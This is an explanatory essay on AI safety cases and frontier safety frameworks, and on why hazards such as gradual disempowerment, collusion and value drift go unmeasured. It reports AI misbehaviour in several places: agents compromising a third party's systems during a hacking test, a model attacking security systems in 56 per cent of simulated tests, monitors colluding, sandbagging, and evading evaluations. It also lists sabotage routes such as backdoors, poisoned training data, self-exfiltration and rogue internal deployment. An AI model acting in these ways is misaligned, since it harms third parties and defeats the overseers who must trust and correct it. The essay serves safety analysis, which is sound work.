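# What AI safety cases leave out because it cannot yet be measured

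## Safety cases, safety frameworks and what it means for a risk to be unmeasured

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft have written them for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that are among the most capable available. Most of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests of the model, but some of the harms people fear from AI, such as a slow loss of human influence over institutions or hidden coordination between AI systems, have no good test. A developer can leave such a harm out of the argument or assess it by judgement, and someone who reads only the conclusion cannot tell which the developer has done.

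### Origins in other industries

The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the method's spread to offshore oil (after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988), the railways (after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment) and most recently high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Regulators in these industries moved from prescribing designs to setting goals. The operator, which knows the plant better than the regulator does, chooses how to meet the goals and must then show that it has met them.

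This lets the party seeking approval choose much of what is examined. The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, not long after contractors had prepared a safety case for it. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the official review, said in a speech to the nuclear industry that the case "missed obvious risks" and was a lot of paper calling the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". Existing methods could have found those hazards, but the safety case format alone had not made anyone look in the right places. AI developers face the harder problem of hazards that are not obvious. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, concede that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking and that industries adopt them largely because they seem sensible.

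### The parts of an AI safety case

Two papers from 2024 supplied most of the vocabulary for AI. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments that a developer might make. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, described the whole document and the decision it serves. They give it four parts:

- **Scope:** the system, its safeguards, who will have access to it, and the period and conditions for which the argument holds.
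- **Objectives:** the top claim, which says what "safe enough" means. In their illustrative sketch, the developer must show a yearly chance below one in ten million of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- **Arguments:** the sub-claims that together imply the top claim, with the reasoning that connects them.
- **Evidence:** the observable facts under the sub-claims, such as test results, expert judgements and records of how the company works.

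The developer writes the safety case, usually before a major decision such as whether to release a model. A reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and then it goes to whoever makes the decision, perhaps the board or a regulator. The developer has to overcome a presumption that the system is unsafe.

Reviewers must check whether the evidence supports each sub-claim and whether the sub-claims, if true, establish the top claim. The second check can fail even when the first succeeds, because the system may cause harm in a way no sub-claim mentions. To conclude that the system is safe enough, a developer must show that the examined hazards are under control and also defend the completeness claim, which is that those hazards make up all, or nearly all, of the relevant risk. No test of the model could establish the completeness claim, and the closest support for it in the sketch by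 Buhl and colleagues is a report on how the developer identified risks, with a taxonomy and some outside verification.

Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument relies on measures around the model, such as monitoring, to prevent a catastrophe. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model behaving well even though it could do serious harm, and a deference argument relies on assurances from AI advisers that have earned credibility. Buhl and colleagues expected early cases to rely on inability, since developers already had tests for dangerous abilities and far less to support the other three arguments. In 2024, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, judged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more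 advanced than those that existed then.

Some safety engineers think AI safety cases rely too much on testing. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, with bird-strike tests as one step among many. In the AI literature, they argue, a model counts as safe because the developer looked for problems at release and found none. If they are right, a hazard that no existing test could reveal tends to be left out of the safety case.

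### Safety frameworks and risk reports

Developers publish two other kinds of document that overlap with safety cases. One is the frontier safety framework, a company's standing policy on severe risks. It sets out which risks the company tests for and what the company does when a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for added safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by an organisation that evaluates frontier models, counts twelve companies with such policies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The most common threat models, or accounts of how a particular harm could happen, are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research.

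A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system. The larger difference is that a safety case requires the developer to justify more. According to Buhl and colleagues, showing that a model sits below every threshold in the framework is not yet a safety case. The developer must also explain why staying below those thresholds keeps the risk acceptable. If the framework lists only three hazards, a developer who builds a safety case on it has to justify leaving out others.

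A risk report is a company's periodic account of how large its catastrophic risks are, given its models and safeguards. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it releases a new model. Each report covers all publicly deployed models and some internal ones, states the criteria Anthropic used to choose its threat models, and explains whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

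People disagree about whether safety cases or risk reports treat uncertainty more honestly. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, an essay on an online forum, argues that writing a safety case turns researchers into advocates who are under pressure to make the company look good. A risk report can instead set out evidence on both sides, including where the evidence is too thin to rule a risk out. The essay also gives the main objection, which is that the developer should bear the burden of proof, and a mere compilation of evidence relieves it of that burden. Neither format helps with a hazard that nobody has listed, but for a listed hazard that nobody can measure, the burden of proof matters a great deal. If the developer bears it, missing evidence counts against release, whereas in a risk report missing evidence is one finding among others, and readers decide how much weight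 to give it.

### From a test result to a claim

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot to the public, and one fear is that a novice could use it to build a biological weapon. The developer cannot test that directly, so it picks a proxy task, a safer exercise that someone would have to manage in order to carry out the real thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI (2024)* lays out the same chain for cyberattacks, from risk model to proxy task to evaluation result. For the novice, the chain might run as follows:

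- **Top claim:** releasing the model in this way poses no unacceptable risk.
- **Sub-claim:** the model does not make a novice much more likely to succeed in producing a dangerous virus.
- **Proxy claim:** novices with the model complete comparable laboratory work about as often as novices without it.
- **Evidence:** a trial that compares the two groups.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

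The result supports the proxy claim, though less firmly than it might seem from the raw numbers. With only nine successes, the ratio between the groups' success rates could plausibly be from about 0.25 to 2.6. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A developer could fairly write that these models gave novices no very large advantage, but not that they gave novices no advantage at all.

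Each further step in the argument needs its own defence. Most of the participants were undergraduates, who may differ from a determined attacker, and the finding does not carry over to later models. Inferring ability from performance on particular tasks is a general weak point. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case (2026)* lists this as one of that case's gaps, because the evaluations observe behaviour in specific tasks while the safety claim concerns the absence of dangerous capabilities. The choice of test also affects the conclusion. Models already outperformed experts on written biology benchmarks, so a developer relying on those alone would have expected a bigger effect in the laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

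Even so, this hazard counts as measured. If thirty people in the AI group had finished the sequence, the sub-claim would have failed and the developer would have had to argue from safeguards instead. A hazard is unmeasured when no accepted evaluation yields evidence that could change a decision in this way.

### Four ways for a hazard to be unmeasured

**The harm has no agreed definition.** In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Both definitions assume that people can tell when the harm has happened. Feakins and colleagues take the example of goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards an objective that differs from the one they intended. They ask who decides when this becomes a hazardous event, and whether it does so only at billions of dollars of damage, at some number of foreseeable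 deaths, or in a superintelligent model that schemes. Definitions of catastrophe also differ. Clymer and colleagues suggest thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues set higher figures and add "significant adverse disruption to the social and political order", which they do not quantify.

**Public benchmarks don't test for some defined risks.** *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the abilities and tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6 per cent of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The count excludes the specialised tests that developers run themselves, and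 METR found that several companies commit to evaluating automated AI research. The evidence for a gap in widely used public benchmarks is therefore stronger than the evidence for a gap in testing overall.

**A test exists but is no longer conclusive.** A test saturates when models score so high that it cannot distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". People can also stop trusting a test that has not saturated. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that systems might strategically change their behaviour to pass evaluations. Anthropic now cites AI's growing ability to detect and manipulate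 testing as a reason it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard on misaligned systems.

**Harm can arise across many models and institutions even when each model passes its own tests.** *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* says that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that were each tested successfully, and that these failures often take time to build up. It proposes assembling the agents as they will be deployed and observing them over many rounds, which a company can do for its own product but nobody can do for a national economy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* describes gradual loss of control as a harm of this wider kind, with no single agent behind it and no single defining event. It places much of the remedy downstream, in how society integrates AI.

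The early definitions fit such harms badly. Clymer and colleagues include a step for interactions, but only between parts of one developer's "macrosystem", meaning its models and the software and staff around them. They hold that a macrosystem causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without it. If ten companies sell interchangeable models whose combined use causes harm, that condition may not hold for any of the ten, and each could present a sound safety case.

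Three hazards of this kind recur in the debate. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment (2025)* argues that this could happen without any single transformative advance in AI. Collusion is open or hidden coordination between AI systems against the interests of the people they serve or of third parties. Value drift is a change over time in what a model or its users pursue or approve of.

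Buhl and colleagues, who helped bring safety cases to AI, knew that the method did not fit hazards like these well. They listed among their open questions how to address risks "less closely tied to dangerous capabilities", such as systemic risks, and they added in a footnote that safety cases might need arguments about the diffuse effects of a system's widespread use. They still concentrated on capabilities because, they said, developers' existing safety frameworks did so.

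## How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide which risks get a threshold

Developers tend to begin their safety cases with the hazards in their own safety frameworks, so the rules for choosing those hazards also shape the safety cases. OpenAI sets a capability threshold for a risk only if it meets five published criteria. Google DeepMind organises its framework around what it calls critical capability levels. The use of AI to manipulate people is a risk that is hard to measure. OpenAI dropped it from its framework in April 2025, and DeepMind added it to its own that September.

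### OpenAI's five criteria

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated 15 April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI still used version 2 that September to classify a new model, Astra.

OpenAI starts from the belief that only "a limited number of AI capabilities" could pose new risks of severe harm. By severe harm it means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To find the relevant capabilities, OpenAI carries out what it calls a holistic risk assessment, drawing on its own research and on advice from academics, industry bodies and the American government. A capability becomes a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets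 all five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can "construct or adopt capability evaluations" for abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale just described.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost and with the same kind of perpetrator, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
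- Instantaneous or irremediable: once the outcome occurs, people feel its severe harms at once, or those harms are bound to follow because nobody has a "feasible" way to repair the situation.

Because the measurability criterion uses the words "can construct", a risk can meet it before anyone has built the test. But the test must measure something the model can do, and that ability must closely track the harm. A survey of how often officials defer to AI advice would not meet the criterion, even though it is a measurement. When OpenAI announced version 2, it also described Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations", which is a higher standard than being able to construct an evaluation.

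The final criterion joins its two conditions with "or", so a slow harm can qualify if nobody could repair it. OpenAI does not specify whether to judge if a harm can be repaired at the start of a slow process, when repair may be easy, or at the end.

OpenAI considers three capabilities to meet the criteria: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Unlike the other two, faster research injures nobody directly. OpenAI worries that new abilities and risks could appear faster than its staff could detect and manage them, with consequences that it calls "hard-to-predict". It thus accepted a vague causal pathway to thousands of deaths for a capability whose growth it could express as a number. For example, one way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a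 fifth of the time that it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months.

### What tracking commits OpenAI to

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability would significantly increase an existing kind of risk, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing it. A model with Critical capability would create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

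Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. OpenAI's leadership decides what to do after hearing the committee's recommendation.

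This process went further with Astra than with any earlier model. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cyber capability, and began monitoring all use of the model with software tools. OpenAI had also recently had a serious incident, named after the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems. In response to both, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

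OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. Experts then had Astra look for flaws in a hardened browser and operating system, and it found previously unknown ones and chained them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first model with Critical capability and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release.

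Research Categories carry much lighter obligations. OpenAI uses them for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the five criteria. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of harmful actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, where a model performs differently on safety tests than it would in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which covers surviving, copying itself and resisting shutdown;
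- undermining safeguards;
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

For the capabilities in its Research Categories, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, work on better tests and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results periodically. OpenAI does not commit to measuring these capabilities at every major release, and it sets no High or Critical level for them that would by itself require safeguards or stop development. Several of the responses it lists apply only once a model has reached High capability in a Tracked Category. If a model were skilled at deceiving its monitors but below High in biology, cyber and self-improvement, the framework would not require OpenAI to protect against that skill.

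OpenAI puts nuclear weapons in the lighter group, although they can clearly cause severe harm. It gives two reasons. Building one takes scarce material and specialised equipment, and much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company cannot fully study the risk by itself. Only the first reason concerns the size of the risk, since the second is about what OpenAI can find out. OpenAI says it would heighten safeguards in consultation with the American government.

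### Three hard-to-measure hazards against the criteria

OpenAI does not list gradual disempowerment or value drift in either group. It mentions collusion only as one way a model could undermine safeguards, by colluding with the models that oversee it. The table gives one reading of how OpenAI's wording would apply to the three hazards.

| Criterion | Gradual disempowerment | Collusion | Value drift |
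|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the route to severe harm is long |
| Measurable | No | Partly | Partly in models, not in people |
| Severe | Doubtful | Yes, if it enables another severe harm | Doubtful |
| Net new | Yes, because of its scale | Yes | Doubtful in people |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Only in its late stages | Depends on what the systems do | Possibly in people |

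Gradual disempowerment has a plausible pathway through ordinary, lawful decisions. OpenAI designs its safeguards around two main routes to harm, a malicious user and a misaligned model. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that even if developers solved alignment "in every useful sense", competition would push people to hand AI systems more and more authority. That scenario involves neither a malicious user nor a misaligned model.

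The loss of human influence is hard to measure for a related reason. A developer can test whether a model does an accountant's work as well as an accountant does, but the score does not closely track how much influence people lose, which depends on what employers, voters and governments do once such models exist. The same model could leave people with very different amounts of power in two countries with different laws.

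OpenAI might not add gradual disempowerment to its framework even if a good test for it existed, because the hazard also fits poorly with the company's definition of severe harm. People could lose most of their influence over the state while the economy grew and nobody died. Buhl and colleagues' definition would cover that outcome because it includes disruption to the social and political order, but OpenAI's covers it only if deaths or economic losses follow.

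Whether the harm meets the final criterion depends on timing. In the early stages, when a threshold would be most useful, the harm does not meet it because governments can still pass laws and companies can change course, which makes the harm remediable. The criterion is met only in the late stages, when the people who would want to reverse the process no longer have the power to do so.

Collusion between AI systems comes closest to qualifying for a threshold. If an AI monitor hid a cyberattack by the model it was supposed to watch, the harm could be severe, new and immediate. Researchers can partly test for this by putting the two models in a sealed environment and counting how often the monitor reports bad behaviour. But the test covers only the pairs of models they thought to combine, and a released model will also interact with other companies' systems. Slower kinds of collusion would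 meet fewer of the criteria. If shopping agents from several firms learned to keep prices high, the total cost might be enormous, but the harm would not be immediate, and regulators could remedy it by ordering the firms to stop and pay compensation.

Value drift in a model is partly measurable, because a developer can put the same questions to successive versions and compare the answers. But this measures a tendency, and OpenAI's criterion refers only to capabilities. A developer that notices the drift can also retrain or withdraw the model, so the harm is remediable. Drift in people is harder to measure, because no test of a model before release could show what its users will approve of ten years later. Books, television and social media have all changed what people approve of, so it would also be hard to show that the outcome is new. Nobody can restore a population's earlier values the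 way a company can restore an earlier model, and some people would object to the attempt.

The measurability criterion is therefore only part of the reason these hazards don't get a threshold. It is probably the main obstacle for collusion, but OpenAI would also have to broaden its definition of severe harm to give the other two a threshold.

### How persuasion left OpenAI's framework

Version 1 of OpenAI's framework included persuasion, with risk levels up to Critical. According to Fortune (2025), the company's policy at the time was to release no model that presented more than a "medium" risk, so a model could in principle have been withheld for being too persuasive. Version 2 removed persuasion and did not make it a Research Category.

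OpenAI gives two reasons. It believes that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", such as laws and technical standards for showing where content came from. It also says that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria, without saying which ones they fail. Persuasion does not obviously fail on measurability, since OpenAI had already defined levels of it for version 1 and says that it continues to study how persuasive its models are. It more likely fails the requirements that harm be severe and that it be immediate or irreparable, because propaganda usually works slowly and other people can expose and answer it. But successful persuasion may be unusually hard to undo, because the people persuaded may see nothing to correct.

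OpenAI now handles persuasion through its ordinary policies. It prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, campaign or lobby, and it investigates influence operations. These measures may well prevent more harm than a threshold would have, but none of them sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would hold a model back.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company wrote this document to meet European and Californian legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework, which states the company's own priorities and leaves out manipulation, "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

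### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases in training

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Most earlier discussion of AI safety cases concerned the decision to release a model. The Hugging Face incident had shown that a model could do damage outside the company while its developers were still testing it.

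OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* groups the guidelines under technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents, and misalignment is the only risk named in those headings. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's account of its wider practice published two months later, is organised similarly. It covers sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against "misuse and misalignment at scale" after release. Misuse and misalignment are also the two routes to harm in the Preparedness Framework.

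OpenAI says the documentation should ideally amount to a full safety case, but it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI has "emergent complexity at each new level" of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. If each new level of capability can bring behaviour that nobody saw in the previous model, a list of hazards that was complete for that model may not be complete for the next. OpenAI is still working on a framework that would turn the guidelines into fixed practice.

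The Hugging Face incident also gave OpenAI a way to test for misalignment. The company took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in the incident, and built a simulation in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests when run without its usual safeguards. Astra never tried. The result does not establish how Astra behaves elsewhere, but it is evidence that could have changed a decision. OpenAI could collect it because the harm had happened at a particular time and place, and engineers could reconstruct it. Collusion could produce a similar incident, but it is hard to imagine one for gradual disempowerment, because each step might look like a sensible business decision.

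### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind builds its Frontier Safety Framework around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without measures to reduce it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced the third version in September 2025 and an update, version 3.1, in April 2026. Before releasing a model that has reached a relevant critical level, DeepMind conducts a safety case review, with a detailed analysis of how it has reduced the risk to a manageable level.

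Version 3.1 of DeepMind's framework added lower capability levels in some domains, called tracked capability levels, to help the company notice and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. These levels don't extend the framework to new kinds of harm. OpenAI uses "tracked" differently, for risks that get its full set of thresholds and safeguards.

#### Harmful manipulation

The third version of DeepMind's framework added a new kind of harm, harmful manipulation. Its critical level covers models that someone could misuse to alter, "systematically and substantially", what people think and do as they interact with the model in specified high-stakes settings. The misuse must also lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

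DeepMind says the new level puts into practice its earlier research on identifying and evaluating the mechanisms of manipulation, and that it will keep investing in understanding and measuring the risk. The announcement describes no specific test and no score that would put a model at the critical level. DeepMind therefore created the level on the basis of a research programme, while openly treating measurement as unfinished. That might have met OpenAI's written criterion, since DeepMind evidently believed it could construct an evaluation, but it would be harder to reconcile with OpenAI's description of tracked areas as those with mature evaluations.

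DeepMind's definition of the harm probably helped. It requires someone misusing the model, a specified context and a substantial change in what people believe or do, whereas "persuasion" could refer to almost any conversation. A researcher could choose one context, such as a financial decision, instruct a model to push volunteers towards a bad choice, and compare them with volunteers who had read ordinary written material. This experiment would still be a long way from measuring severe harm to society, but its result could surprise the company.

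Value drift in users mostly falls outside this definition. DeepMind allows for influence that builds up over many interactions, which OpenAI's final criterion discourages including. But if a popular assistant slowly changed what its users cared about without anyone intending it, that would not be misuse. DeepMind made a vague hazard more testable by narrowing it, which excluded unintended influence, among other things.

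#### Misalignment

DeepMind took a different approach to the possibility that a misaligned model might interfere with its operators' ability to direct, modify or shut it down. The previous version of its framework had exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning", intended to give warning when a model starts to think deceptively. Version 3 added further protocols, tied to the critical levels for machine learning research, which concern models that could accelerate AI development to a potentially destabilising degree. DeepMind has also published a safety case about scheming, which rests on models lacking the abilities they would need to scheme.

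Flynn and colleagues explain that a model at that level could do great damage through "undirected action", and that developers would probably give it a role in building and running other AI systems. DeepMind therefore extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of such models, which can pose a risk before any customer has access.

DeepMind decides when precautions are due by measuring a model's research ability, so it does not need a reliable test of whether the model is misaligned. When that ability is high enough, the company has to argue in a safety case that the risk is manageable. This gets around part of the measurement problem, but DeepMind still has to address misalignment in the safety case, and misalignment is harder to measure.

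A developer could in principle do the same for gradual disempowerment. It might set a threshold at the point where models can do most office work as well as people, and require an argument about the social effects before releasing a model that reaches it. That argument would be hard to write, because DeepMind can monitor its own models and restrict their access but has no comparable control over parliaments, labour markets, or competitors who sell similar models. The requirement would at least make the company write down its assumptions about all three.

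### Whether a threshold needs a test

The main argument for requiring thresholds to be measurable is that they are supposed to trigger action. METR found that frontier safety policies set conditions for halting development or deployment, and include evaluations intended to bring out a model's full capabilities. If nobody can tell whether a model has reached a threshold, nobody can tell whether the company has broken its promise. OpenAI says it wants "thresholds we can measure" so that it knows when models become capable enough to pose a risk. The delays to Astra show that such a threshold can disrupt a company's plans. It is hard to see how a rule against releasing models that "contribute too much to disempowerment" could have stopped a training run, because staff who wanted to continue could always have said that the limit was still some way off.

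One argument for keeping the list short is that evaluations and safeguards take staff and computing power, so a company that tried to cover every conceivable harm might do a worse job on biological weapons. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would receive attention in proportion to their size.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objects that this approach covers only "specific named and measurable things that might go wrong". Because a risk must meet all five criteria, one that is plausible, severe, new and irreversible still gets no threshold if nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI also has a poor incentive to develop new tests, since it decides how much to spend on them and a successful test would place it under a new restriction. It promises to invest in measurement for Research Categories but sets no budget or deadline, and it makes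 no such promise for persuasion, gradual disempowerment or value drift.

The framework contains evidence for this objection. Its Research Category for sandbagging covers the possibility that a model hides its abilities, which would make test results unreliable. One of OpenAI's responses is to assume a "conservative upper bound" on what the model can do. For Critical capabilities, its guideline is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In both cases OpenAI treats ignorance as a reason for caution. But a risk that OpenAI cannot measure does not become a Tracked Category, so those rules never apply to it.

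OpenAI also relies on judgement after a risk has qualified for a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, calls version 2 clearly better than version 1, but points out that the sections on safeguards generally give no required level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, being able to measure a capability does not guarantee a binding rule, and the contrast between firm thresholds for measured risks and loose judgement for all others is too weak to support OpenAI's argument.

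A defender of the criteria could reply that some judgements are easier to check than others. Outside experts can examine the flaws that Astra exploited and disagree with OpenAI about what they mean, but they would have much less to examine if the company announced that its models had an acceptable effect on human influence. This seems a good reason not to make an untested hazard the sole ground for stopping a release, at least under a voluntary policy that the company enforces itself, but a weaker reason for having no duties at all. Even without a pre-release test, a developer could name the hazard, publish its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, collect data after release, and say what finding would change its mind.

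In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a threshold before it had a test for it. It called for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with developers having to show adequate safeguards at each step. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, the proposal does not specify where the first limit lies or what evidence a developer would need to pass.

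## Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and METR's outside assessments

Anthropic can treat a risk as a priority without having a test for it. One of the four dangers in its first full risk report, published in February 2026, is that AI automates scientific research and upsets the global balance of power. Anthropic's staff had no agreed estimate of how likely that was. The company published a second report in August, and METR reviewed parts of both.

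### How Anthropic chooses its priorities

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rates four kinds of catastrophic risk. It rates the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models, and the risk that they help someone make known chemical or biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rates the risk from automated research as "very low". It rates the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons highest, as low but "with substantial uncertainty", and calls that threat model "inherently uncertain".

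Anthropic uses "catastrophic risks" to mean the worst harms that advanced AI might do, such as threats to humanity's existence or a "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its definition sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses, so a lasting loss of human influence over the state could qualify. OpenAI's definition would also require deaths or economic losses.

Anthropic chooses its priority threat models by four criteria:

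- A combination of high potential damage and high likelihood. Anthropic sometimes makes a rough estimate of expected damage, multiplying the probability of each potential harm by its size and adding up the results. At other times it reasons informally.
- A clear role for AI in creating risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions create.
- Scenarios that "survive sanity checks considering historical analogies". Anthropic gives lower priority to attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern.
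- Some additional factors, such as whether work on one threat would help with others, and how hard it would be to get early warning and respond in time.

Measurability is not one of those factors. The early-warning factor even favors including threats that are hard to see coming, because Anthropic considers prevention more appropriate for them. The two companies' treatment of cyberattacks reflects the difference. OpenAI tracks cyberattacks and has plenty of tests for them. Anthropic has other work on cyberattacks but does not make them a priority threat model in either report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

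For a risk without precedent, the first criterion depends heavily on judgement, because nobody can work out a probability from past cases. People who disagree about the probability therefore have no obvious way to settle it. Such a risk can still rank high even if it is fairly unlikely, provided the harm would be large enough. Anthropic thinks the value at stake in automated research "could be a multiple" of what is at stake in its other threat models.

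The second criterion is easier to meet for harms that could not happen without AI, such as a model sabotaging its own developer, than for harms in which AI is one cause among many. For example, if citizens lost influence because companies cut staff, officials deferred to software and parliaments did nothing about either, it would be hard to tell how much of the loss AI had caused.

The check against history looks like the most serious obstacle for a new kind of risk. Anyone proposing a harm that has never happened has to rely on the exception and give specific reasons to expect a break with the past. This is a useful filter for terrorism, where chemical and biological attacks have been rare and caused limited casualties. Anthropic does not seem to apply it as strictly elsewhere. In the chapter on known weapons, it discusses past attacks and the economic cost of COVID-19, but in the chapter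 on automated research, it offers no historical comparison and relies on its "best working guess" that this threat is the most likely to transform the world. An unprecedented risk can therefore be included, at least when the company's own staff find the argument for it convincing.

Anthropic deliberately keeps the list short because it believes it will develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by "spreading ourselves thin". It has research teams studying many other risks, including job losses, political bias and the encouragement of users' delusions, but gives those risks no overall rating.

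For its priority threat models, Anthropic estimates the risk its systems add to the risk from other companies' systems, and then the risk if every AI developer had similar models and practices. The industry-wide estimate could reveal harm that many companies' models cause together, but Anthropic doesn't make it for other risks.

### The eight pathways to sabotage

Anthropic's sabotage threat model concerns an AI model that a powerful organisation relies on heavily. The model uses its access to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. In February Anthropic examined eight ways this could happen:

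- diffuse sandbagging, where a model regularly does safety research worse than it could;
- targeted sabotage of safety research, through a few costly bugs or altered experiments;
- backdoors in code that later misaligned models could use;
- poisoned training data for future models;
- escape, where a model copies itself to an outside server and keeps itself running;
- a rogue internal deployment, in which a copy of the model runs unmonitored on Anthropic's own systems;
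- sabotage of research at other AI developers;
- sabotage of decisions within major governments.

Six of the eight pathways take place inside Anthropic, where it expects its models to get many of their most powerful opportunities first. For each one, Anthropic describes how often a model would have to misbehave and how complex its actions would have to be, and rates the obstacles as weak, moderate or strong.

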